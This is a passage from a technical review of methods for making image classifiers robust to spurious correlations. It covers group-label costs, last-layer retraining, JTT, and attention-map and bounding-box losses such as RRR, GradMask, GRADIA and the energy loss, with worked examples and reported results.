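In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) varied the share of worst-group images in the set used to retrain the last layer. For CelebA, they started with 92 images from each of the four groups, then replaced some of the blond men with blond women, which kept the total and the class balance constant. With a quarter of the blond men left, the set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

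Across two image and two text datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced, on average, 67% of the total gain over standard training. On Waterbirds, the results became erratic when less than 20% of the worst-group images remained, which was fewer than ten images.

LaBonte and colleagues also retrained the last layer with no group labels, balancing only the two classes. On Waterbirds this gave 92.6% accuracy, as good as their version of DFR at 92.4%. They warn, however, that the Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so training on it provides that balance without group labels. CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, and there the method reached 73.7%, compared with 87.0% for DFR and 41.9% without class balancing.

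LaBonte and colleagues' cheapest variant also needs no extra images. It trains on 95% of the training set and retrains the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on the full training set, on three of the four datasets, without using group labels for tuning. They could not explain why it works, since both parts of the data are equally skewed.

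*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, which reweights the training data using a small reference set. It reached 89.8% accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images. POTER also uses group-labelled validation images to select the final model, so it may need more than 60 labelled images in total.

A developer may instead have group labels for only part of the training set. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) considers the ways the unlabelled images could be assigned to groups, given the likely size of each group, and trains the classifier for the worst one. This was more accurate than group DRO with partial labels, and both methods became more accurate on the minority groups as the number of labels grew.

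### Guessing the groups from a first model

If a network has learned to rely on the background, its mistakes can be used to find the images with the unusual background. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does this in two stages. It first trains a network briefly in the standard way and collects the training images that the network gets wrong. It then trains a new network on all the images, but repeats each image from this error set many times.

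If the first stage runs for too long, the network memorises the exceptions and the error set ends up empty. On Waterbirds, stopping the first stage after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked best.

The error set is a rough guess at the groups. Liu and colleagues give the precision and recall for waterbirds on land and how over-represented the other groups are, from which one can work out the approximate contents:

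| Group | In the training set | In the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, which follow the background rule but are included because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped each image in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups matters and the choice of individual images hardly does.

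*Correct-N-Contrast* (CnC, 2022) also begins with a standard network, but uses its predictions to choose which images to compare when training a second network. The second network learns similar features for images of the same class that got different predictions, and different features for images of different classes that got the same prediction. For example, suppose the first network calls a gull at sea a waterbird, but calls a gull and a woodpecker in a forest landbirds. Training then makes the features of the two gulls more similar, and those of the forest gull and the woodpecker less similar.

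*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduces AFR, which combines guessing the groups with last-layer retraining. AFR sets aside part of the training data and fits a new last layer to it, giving more weight to images that the first network classifies poorly. These images need no group labels or manual balancing. Fitting the layer takes less than a minute if the developer has stored the features.

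In *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), LaBonte and colleagues compare the finished network with a copy saved early in training and select the images on which the two disagree most. They then use those images to adjust the existing last layer rather than retrain it from scratch. SELF needs class labels only for the selected images, sometimes as few as 20.

All of these methods except CnC and AFR have at least one version that relies on a partly trained network. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead uses a fully trained network, which has memorised each exception separately, so its predictions on the exceptions change easily. Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to every training image and records which predictions flip.

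### The group labels used for tuning

Papers often describe methods such as JTT as working without group labels. This is true of the training images. However, a developer must still choose the length of the first stage, the number of repetitions and the usual training settings, and Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. The table counts these labels as well:

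| Method | Waterbirds labels for training | Waterbirds labels for tuning | Waterbirds accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 4,795 | 1,199 | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 1,199 | same images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| SSA | 1,199 | same images | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CnC | 0 | 1,199 | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| JTT | 0 | 1,199 | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SELF | 0 | about 600 | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 0 | 0 | 92.6% | 73.7% |
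| Standard training | 0 | 1,199 | 72.6% | 47.2% |

The results come from several papers, so small differences mean little. By this count, JTT needs as many group labels as DFR. DFR does better on both datasets because it also trains on the labels.

When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT without group labels, choosing its settings by average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues got about the same accuracy from standard training with default settings, so JTT had almost no advantage left. *Learning from Failure*, a similar method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA.

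The average probably explains part of this drop. If they weighted it by the training mix, as they did for their reported Waterbirds averages, a fall from 87% to 47% on waterbirds on land would lower the average by only half a point, and almost any gain on the other groups would outweigh it.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods and acknowledges that all of them still use group information to select the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts earlier methods into three tiers, based on whether they use group labels on the training set, only on the validation set, or not at all. JTT, CnC and DFR are all in the middle tier.

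#### Tuning with few or no labels

Tuning doesn't require a fully labelled validation set. On Waterbirds, JTT still reached 86.9% with about 120 labelled images, but dropped to 76.0% with 60. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labels, slightly higher than its result with all of them. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still works with 1% of its tuning labels.

Chance affects accuracy estimates more as the sets shrink. If the true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error of an estimate is 3.5 percentage points with 133 images, 11 with 13 images, and 15 with seven. A developer who compares twenty settings on seven images will mostly pick one that scored highest by chance.

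In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group labels from an automatic tool led to a better test result than the true labels did on Follicles, a dataset whose validation set has very few minority images. With the true labels, the setting that scored best on the validation images was a poor choice, and another setting would have reached 81.1% average group accuracy on the test images, beating the automatic labels.

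Without any group labels, developers need a substitute score. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst class. This is a weak signal on CelebA, where men make up 6% of the blond validation images. If accuracy on blond men fell from 80% to 40%, accuracy on the blond class would fall by only 2.4 points. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* tunes on worst-group accuracy over groups it infers itself, so the score's reliability depends on how well those groups match the real ones.

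In the POTER experiments, a version tuned on average validation accuracy reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% when group labels were available. But the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so average accuracy on it heavily penalises reliance on the background and provides much of the information that group labels would have given. To build such a set from ordinary photographs, someone would have to label the backgrounds.

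### When nobody knows which feature to label

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the groups still requires knowing the spurious feature in advance if tuning uses group labels.

Kumar's method uses no group labels except to measure the result. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain from the same rebalancing with true group labels, which reached 85.8%.

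An approximate description of the feature may also be enough. In additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO seemed to keep its high worst-group accuracy when the groups it was given did not quite match the real ones.

Sometimes the type of spurious feature is known but its values are too varied to list, as with the backgrounds in ImageNet-9. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* retrains the last layer on images whose backgrounds have been swapped at random. This improved accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds, objects against black backgrounds, and objects pasted onto paintings. The method needs no background labels, but making the training images requires cutting out the objects. The gain was small on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than background.

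### When a group is empty

Reweighting cannot help a group with no training images. In Waterbirds-100%, for example, group DRO can reweight only two groups, and in both the background matches the bird type.

Having no training images of the other two groups matters less if some can be found elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that networks trained without any minority images had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set that included minority images raised it to 89.9% and 89.0%. The networks had learned useful features of birds and hair even though the spurious feature always agreed with the label in their training images.

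DFR does not always work this well. In a test with coloured digits, it reached 91.6% when 95% of the digits had the usual colour for their class and 77.3% when all of them did. The hardest test paired an easy spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a difficult core feature, a small photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, the network's features held too little information about the vehicles for a new last layer to recover.

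The missing images therefore have to be collected, which often takes little annotator time. Suppose a large pool of bird photographs has the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set and already has class labels. About 5% of the waterbirds are on land, so an annotator would have to look at about 1,000 waterbirds to find 50 on land. At 4.9 seconds each, this would take 81 minutes. Without class labels, the annotator would have to look through about 4,300 photographs, and someone would also have to identify the birds.

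### When there are several spurious features

Each additional binary spurious feature doubles the number of groups, so a dataset with two classes and five such features has 64 groups. NICO also has 64 possible groups, one for each combination of animal and surroundings.

Dividing a dataset into more groups does not add images, so the groups get smaller. If half of the 56 waterbirds on land also had a watermark, the smallest group would have 28 images. If the watermark were as strongly correlated with the class as the background is, only about three of the 56 might go against both correlations, too few to be representative however they are weighted.

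Training may also become slower with more groups. For a simplified (convex) setting, Sagawa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error that is proportional to m/√T, apart from a small logarithmic term, where m is the number of groups and T is the number of steps. Going from four groups to 64 therefore takes at least 256 times as many steps for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and they did train networks with 64 groups in additional experiments.

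One remedy is to merge groups for training. CivilComments, a collection of online comments, is labeled for mentions of eight identities, and one comment can mention several. Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, and tested it on 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. They note, though, that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well, so merging the groups may explain little of the gain.

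An error set avoids the multiplication of groups because it collects exceptions to every rule the first network follows, however many rules there are. Tuning by worst-group accuracy brings the problem back, because each small group then needs enough validation images.

### When annotators disagree

Workers in the crowd study by Xuan and colleagues departed from the most common answer about 18% of the time. If the same share of background labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 46 of the 56 waterbirds on land would be labeled correctly, but 190 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would also be labeled as being on land. About four fifths of the images labeled as waterbirds on land would then actually show waterbirds on water.

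Group DRO seems to tolerate surprisingly many such errors. On CelebA with 10% of the validation labels, SSA's second network classified 83.6% of blond men and 95.1% of blond women correctly. Because blond women are much more common, about half of the images it labeled as blond men showed women. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.0%, no lower than with true labels. With 5% of the validation labels, only about two fifths of the images labeled as blond men showed men, and worst-group accuracy was 86.7%.

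In medical images, *SpurCon* (2026) compares the effects of errors in expert labels and estimated labels. When the same share of labels was corrupted, worst-group accuracy was higher with the expert labels.

Errors in the class labels of a small reference set lower accuracy more noticeably, because they give the network the wrong class as well as the wrong group. When 30% of the class labels in POTER's reference set were wrong, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%.

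Extra checks are most useful in the rare groups, where the errors are concentrated. In the Waterbirds example, 236 images are labelled "waterbird on land". Showing each of them to two more people takes 472 judgements, or 39 minutes, and a majority vote would remove most of the images that don't belong in the group. Getting two more votes on every training image would take 13 hours.

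## Attention maps drawn by people

Standard training cannot use a drawn map of the relevant region, because it only compares the network's prediction with the class label. Researchers therefore add a second loss term that is high when the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

### The RRR loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Their loss, RRR for short, penalises large gradients on pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant:

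$$L = -\sum_n \sum_k y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \; + \; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, where y<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if image n belongs to class k and ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, x<sub>nd</sub> is pixel d of image n, and A<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the pixel is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term is the usual penalty on large weights. An image without a drawn map has only zeros in A, so it affects only the prediction loss.

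For example, take an image of four pixels, two of a bird and two of water, all with a brightness of 0.44. A very simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results up to a score z, and converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) that the image shows a waterbird. With two classes, the gradient in the second term works out as (1 − 2p) times the pixel's weight. Here are two such classifiers, with invented weights:

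| Pixel | A | Water classifier: weight | Gradient | Bird classifier: weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, left | 0 | 1.0 | −0.80 | 2.7 | −2.16 |
| Bird, right | 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 2.0 | −1.60 |
| Water, left | 1 | 2.0 | −1.60 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| Water, right | 1 | 1.5 | −1.20 | 0.1 | −0.08 |

Both classifiers have z = 2.2 and p = 0.90, so both have a prediction loss of 0.105. The penalty is 1.60² + 1.20² = 4.00 for the water classifier but 0.16² + 0.08² = 0.03 for the bird classifier. If λ<sub>1</sub> is 0.026, the prediction loss plus the weighted penalty is 0.209 for the water classifier and 0.106 for the bird classifier.

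The logarithm keeps the penalty from disappearing on images the network classifies with high confidence. Without it, the gradient would be p(1 − p) times the weight, which is only about 1% of the weight at p = 0.99. In the RRR version, the gradient is instead zero at p = 0.5, whatever the weights are, so a network can avoid the penalty by predicting 50% for every image. This fits Ross and colleagues' observation that the network did no better than guessing when they set λ<sub>1</sub> too high.

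They recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss, and found that setting λ<sub>1</sub> ten times too high or too low made little difference. This rule doesn't require group labels, which most methods that guess the groups need for tuning. However, they tested it only on small networks and simple data.

The main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. With standard training, the network's accuracy on the test images was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to about 96%.

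Not every image needs a map. On a toy dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images that either of two rules could classify equally well, Ross and colleagues needed maps for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch from one rule to the other. When they put images with maps into every training batch, 50 maps were enough.

They also tried a version without drawn maps, which marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains a second network that has to learn a different rule. An expert can then compare the two networks and choose one. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was as accurate as one trained on digits without squares.

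### GradMask and ActDiff

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, apply a similar penalty to medical scans in which someone has outlined the lesion. The version they tested adds this term to the loss:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial \, |\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_0|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - x_{\text{seg}}) \right\|_2$$

Here ŷ<sub>1</sub> and ŷ<sub>0</sub> are the network's scores for "ill" and "healthy", and x<sub>seg</sub> is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Because the term uses the difference between the scores, it doesn't penalize a feature that raises both equally, and such a feature doesn't affect the answer. In the four-pixel example, z is the difference between the scores, so the gradients are the weights. The penalty is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 for the water classifier and 0.22 for the bird classifier, and it doesn't fall to zero at p = 0.5.

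Simpson and colleagues trained on only 64 or 128 images at a time and measured AUC, the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. GradMask raised the average AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 for the liver and by about 0.01 for the pancreas and the heart, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. These changes were about as large as the differences between repeated runs.

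*ActDiff* does not use gradients with respect to the pixels. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, make a copy of each image and shuffle the pixels outside the mask. A gull in a bamboo forest becomes a gull in green and brown noise. They run both versions through the network and add the distance between the resulting features to the loss:

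$$\lambda \, \| o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \|_2$$

where o<sub>l</sub> is the list of feature values at layer l. If the features are (3, 1, 4) for the original and (3, 1, 0) for the copy, the distance is 4. All of it comes from the third feature, which presumably responds to bamboo. Shuffling keeps the background's colours and brightness, and each shuffle is new, so the network cannot learn to recognise the noise.

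### Collecting the maps

A painted mask can be used in all three losses without changes. A scribble is much faster to draw, but it leaves most of the object unmarked. If GradMask treated a scribble on a gull's back as the whole mask, it would penalise the network for using the beak. Training on scribbles therefore has to treat unmarked pixels as unknown, or expand the scribble into a region first. *DUE* (2024) lists HAICS as a method that trains image classifiers on scribbles, and RES as one designed for inaccurate, incomplete and inconsistent maps.

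Eye tracking requires no drawing. A device records where people look while they classify an image, and software turns the recording into a heat map. The values are continuous because people look longer at some places than at others. Lee and colleagues note that eye tracking needs special equipment, so it suits a clinic better than a crowdsourcing site. A gaze map may also include some of the background, because people look at things that they then dismiss.

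Annotators can also correct the network's own heat map. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool that finds images where the heat map overlaps other objects, such as a snowboard next to a person. It suggests a boundary that leaves these objects out, and the user confirms it. In a two-day study, 12 experienced engineers used DeepFuse to revise a gender classifier. All of them achieved higher accuracy and better heat maps than existing techniques, but an engineer's time costs far more than a crowd worker's.

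### GRADIA: draw only where the network goes wrong

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRADIA, which uses quick judgements to decide which images an annotator should draw an attention map for. The annotator looks at the network's heat map and judges whether the highlighted area contains the details needed to classify the image, and whether it contains unrelated details. The heat map counts as reasonable only if it highlights the needed details and no unrelated ones. The annotator then draws a map for every image where the heat map is unreasonable or the prediction is wrong.

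Each of these images adds a prediction loss and an attention loss:

$$\alpha L^{(p)} + (1 - \alpha) L^{(a)}$$

The attention loss L<sup>(a)</sup> is the difference between the network's Grad-CAM map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the drawn map. Developers can set α separately for different kinds of mistakes. For example, if the prediction was right but the Grad-CAM map was unreasonable, a value below 0.5 gives more weight to the attention loss.

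Gao and colleagues tested GRADIA on 5,000 COCO photographs, half of men and half of women. A network may rely on objects such as kitchenware or sports equipment to tell the two apart. They trained a ResNet-50 on 3,500 of the images, and one annotator reviewed its heat maps for another 750 and judged 232 of them unreasonable. The network also misclassified 119 images, and 56 images had both problems, so 295 images needed a hand-drawn attention map. Checking only the predictions would have missed 176 of these.

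They then fine-tuned the network on these images and tested it on another 750. Three people judged whether each heat map was reasonable, and seven rated its quality from 1 to 5.

| Drawn maps used | Number | Accuracy | Overlap with a human map (IoU) | Reasonable maps | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.13% | 0.23 | 45.2% | 2.82 |
| Wrong predictions | 119 | 82.53% | 0.32 | 72.4% | 3.68 |
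| Unreasonable maps | 232 | 81.86% | 0.34 | 79.5% | 3.81 |
| Both | 295 | 82.93% | 0.36 | 81.6% | 3.97 |

Using the 295 drawings improved the heat maps a great deal but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, or six more correct images out of 750, which is not statistically significant. The number of wrong answers with a reasonable heat map rose from 33 to 94. Gao and colleagues noticed that some highlighted areas had shrunk so much that they no longer contained anything recognisable.

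Drawn maps helped more when there were very few training images. In a separate test with a ResNet-18, where every training image had a map, GRADIA raised AUC by 7.7% with one image per class, 3.3% with ten and 1.9% with fifty.

#### What the screening costs

Gao and colleagues do not give a time per drawing, so this estimate uses times measured elsewhere. At 4.5 seconds per question, screening 750 images takes 1.9 hours. Drawing 295 masks at 79 seconds each takes 6.5 hours, for a total of 8.4 hours, compared with 16.5 hours for drawing all 750. Screening saves time only if a drawing takes more than about 15 seconds, so with scribbles at 11 seconds each, it would be quicker to draw on every image.

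Gao and colleagues expected the raters to need more than eight hours to evaluate 3,000 heat maps, at 10 seconds per map. But the fastest rater took three days and the slowest took a week, including breaks. The pay was a $60 gift card, or at most about $7 an hour.

### Newer work on human salience

Other researchers have the network imitate a human map over the whole image. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, start from a method called CYBORG, which adds the mean squared difference between the human map and the network's map for the correct class. They argue that the map for the wrong class matters too, because a two-class network decides by comparing two scores. They tested three additions:

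- *Difference Salience* subtracts the wrong-class map from the correct-class map and trains the result to match the human map.
- *Per-class Salience* trains the correct-class map to match the human map, and the wrong-class map to match its inverse.
- *Contrast Salience* trains the correct-class map to match the human map, and the wrong-class map to match the inverse of the network's own correct-class map.

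They trained each version ten times on three tasks and measured AUC:

| Method | Chest X-rays | Fake irises | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference Salience | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class Salience | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast Salience | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

The clearest gain is on synthetic faces, where most of the test images came from generators not in the training set, but a score of 0.651 is still not far above guessing. On X-rays, all three additions made the network slightly worse. On irises, Contrast Salience improved the result for all seven types of attack. Its overall gain was only 0.004, though, while the runs varied by about 0.09. All four methods use human maps, so the table does not show how much the maps add to standard training.

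### What the results measure

Most of this research does not measure worst-group accuracy:

| Study | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Digits with misleading squares | Average accuracy with random squares |
| Simpson and colleagues | Small medical datasets | AUC |
| Viviano and colleagues | Chest X-rays | AUC with the correlation reversed, overlap with the mask |
| Gao and colleagues | Men and women in photographs | Average accuracy, AUC, overlap, human ratings |
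| Piland and colleagues | X-rays, irises, faces | AUC |
| Lee and colleagues | Waterbirds, Biased CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |

A reversed correlation comes closest to worst-group accuracy, because most of the test images then belong to groups that were rare in training.

Lee and colleagues retrained RRR, GradMask, ActDiff and GRADIA. On Waterbirds, the four methods raised worst-group accuracy from 28% to between 54% and 65%, with ActDiff the highest. On Biased CelebA, standard training for more epochs gave 38%, GradMask gave 8%, and the other three methods gave about 42%. The runs used masks supplied with Waterbirds or generated for the faces, and masks from crowd workers would contain more mistakes.

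### Matching a 0-or-1 mask to a continuous map

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results on Biased CelebA to a mismatch between the masks people draw and the heat maps networks produce. A drawn mask is 1 everywhere on the object and 0 elsewhere, while a heat map also has values in between. If a network recognises a gull by its beak, its heat map has high values on the beak and low values on the wings. An attention loss that compares the maps pixel by pixel counts the low values on the wings as errors, because the mask is 1 there.

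Suppose an image has two bird pixels and two background pixels, so the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). A network that uses only the beak has the attention map (1.0, 0.2, 0, 0). A network that uses the whole bird and some of the background has (1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The sum of absolute differences from the mask is 0.8 for the beak network and 0.7 for the other, so the network that uses the background has the lower loss. With squared differences the gap is wider, 0.64 against 0.19. Gao and colleagues had a different reason for preferring absolute differences. Squared ones gave high losses at the borders of the drawings, where annotators are least precise.

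Grad-CAM's coarse grid worsens the mismatch, especially in a ResNet-50, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), an accurate ResNet-50 produced heat maps that overlapped human masks but matched the masks' boundaries less well.

But this explanation fits only some of the methods. RRR and GradMask penalise values outside the marked region and set no target for those inside, so the beak network would receive no penalty. ActDiff does not compare maps. All three did about as badly as GRADIA on Biased CelebA, or worse, so something else must have contributed. For GradMask, Lee and colleagues suggest that removing everything except the eyes and mouth makes it hard for the network to recognise a face.

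RES explicitly handles imprecise and binary maps, but it can be very slow. When Lee and colleagues tried it on their Biased CelebA dataset, after three hours it had not finished even one of the 2,205 iterations needed.

### Saliency maps that miss what the network uses

Training on a saliency map assumes that the map shows what the network relies on. Input gradients describe the network correctly only for very small changes to the image. For example, a network might output "waterbird" whenever an image contains at least 1,000 water pixels. In a photograph with 20,000 of them, changing any one pixel makes no difference, so every gradient is zero and RRR adds no penalty, even though the network relies only on the water. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero when an image is far from the decision boundary.

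Saliency maps are hard to check on real networks because nobody knows which inputs the networks truly rely on. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used small datasets in which a logical formula determines the class, so they knew which inputs mattered. None of the saliency methods they tested captured all the necessary information in every case, and many gave scores above zero to inputs that had no effect. These were not image datasets, so the problem may be larger or smaller in photographs.

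They also point out that redundant information makes the maps harder to interpret. In 95% of the Waterbirds training images, either the bird or the background alone is enough to get the right answer. A map that highlights only the bird therefore does not prove that the network would ignore the background if the two indicated different classes.

Some evidence also supports the maps. On the toy dataset with two rules, the gradients and LIME, a method that changes parts of the input, both pointed to the pixels of the rule the network had learned. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* tested human masks by deleting the regions they cover, which affected the classifier much more than deleting random regions of the same size. However, some masks that agreed less well with people had an even larger effect, so agreement with a human map is not the same as importance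 to the network.

### The right map with the wrong feature

A network can also learn to produce a convincing heat map without changing how it classifies images. Piland and colleagues deliberately caused this by training networks on fake human maps that marked only the edges of the image. Most of the resulting heat maps highlighted the edges. They call this *passive fooling*, and earlier work had shown that it can be done without losing accuracy.

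Subtracting one class's map from the other's works because only the difference between the two scores decides the answer. Suppose the map for "real" has the value 5 at the edge of the image and 1 on the face, while the map for "fake" has 5 and −1. The first map highlights the edge. Subtracting the second leaves 0 at the edge and 2 on the face, so the network's decision depends on the face. In the examples Piland and colleagues show, the subtracted map revealed more plausible regions. GradMask's penalty also uses the difference between the scores, which should make it harder to fool in this way.

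Ordinary attention guidance isn't designed to mislead, so the more important evidence is whether better maps go with better accuracy. Viviano and colleagues tested this on two X-ray tasks. In the first, the network had to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the ill patients in the training set had been X-rayed from the same side. The validation and test sets reversed both patterns. The researchers measured how much the mask overlapped with a saliency map from a method called integrated gradients.

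| Method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Training on masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had by far the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. GradMask improved the overlap and raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that the network relied less on the direction of the X-ray but did not learn to recognise the disease. For enlarged hearts, the simplest method had the highest AUC and much less overlap than ActDiff, although its results varied more between runs.

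Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation. But they used crude masks, with one circle for all the heart images, which hid only the edges, and bounding boxes for pneumonia. A careful outline might show a closer link between AUC and the saliency maps' overlap with the masks. The two did rise together on the synthetic images, where the network had to count crosses and ignore a marker in the corner. Viviano and colleagues also tuned all the methods on the reversed validation set, which a developer can build only by knowing the spurious feature.

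The penalties can hurt performance when there is no spurious correlation to correct. When hospital and disease were uncorrelated, standard training had an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff had 0.63, with very large differences between runs. GradMask had an AUC of 0.94.

A mask does not help if the spurious feature lies inside the marked region. For example, an annotator who outlines a face to train a smile classifier may include hair that falls across the cheeks, and the network can then keep using hair colour without penalty.

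## Bounding boxes, and how tight a marked region must be

A box takes much less time to draw than a mask, but it includes some background, which a network can keep using. How much this matters depends on how the training uses the box and where the spurious feature is.

### The energy loss

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, propose a loss that suits boxes. It is based on the *EPG score* (from "energy-based pointing game", an existing test of saliency maps), which is the share of the positive saliency that falls inside the box:

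$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw} \, A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

Here A<sup>+</sup> is the saliency map for the correct class with negative values set to zero, and M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The *energy loss* is the negative of this score. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss plus λ times the energy loss, which encourages the network to move its saliency into the box.

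One alternative is GRADIA's attention loss, the average absolute difference between the scaled map and M. Rao and colleagues call it the *L1 loss*.

Suppose a photograph consists of nine cells in three rows, and the box covers the four cells at the top left. The gull fills the two on the left of the box, and everything else is water. One network has a saliency map that highlights only the gull, and another has a map that spreads over the whole box and beyond it (all values invented):

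| Cells | In the box? | Gull map | Spread map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull, upper and lower | Yes | 1.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| Water beside the gull, upper and lower | Yes | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Water at the right edge, upper and lower | Only if enlarged | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Water in the bottom row, three cells | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The gull map has all of its saliency in the box, so its energy loss is −1, the lowest possible value. The spread map has 3.6 of its 4.4 in the box, so its loss is −0.82. The L1 loss ranks them the other way round:

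| | Energy loss, tight box | L1 loss, tight box | Energy loss, enlarged box | L1 loss, enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull map | −1.00 | 0.27 | −1.00 | 0.49 |
| Spread map | −0.82 | 0.13 | −1.00 | 0.18 |

The L1 loss counts every cell of water in the box as an error unless the network highlights it. If the annotator draws the box too large and includes the two cells at the right edge, the gull map has more of these errors and does even worse compared with the spread map. The energy loss of the gull map stays the same. The larger box still has a drawback, because the energy loss no longer penalizes the spread map.

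A map that highlighted only the water inside the box would also have an energy loss of −1, so the loss cannot distinguish the gull from the water next to it. The loss probably works anyway because a convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere in the image. A network that relies on water will usually highlight water outside the box too, which the loss penalizes.

Rao and colleagues also tested per-pixel cross-entropy, the loss from HAICS, and a version of RRR that works with any saliency map. The cross-entropy loss rewards saliency inside the box but does not penalise it outside, so it does not directly train a network to ignore the background.

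### Boxes on 25 images, and boxes drawn too large

Rao and colleagues compared the four losses on PASCAL VOC and COCO, whose photographs often show several classes. They measured classification with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted classes that are right with the share of true classes that the network finds. They used three kinds of ResNet-50: an ordinary one; an X-DNN, for which one saliency method takes little compute; and a B-cos network, whose design shows how much each pixel contributed to a score.

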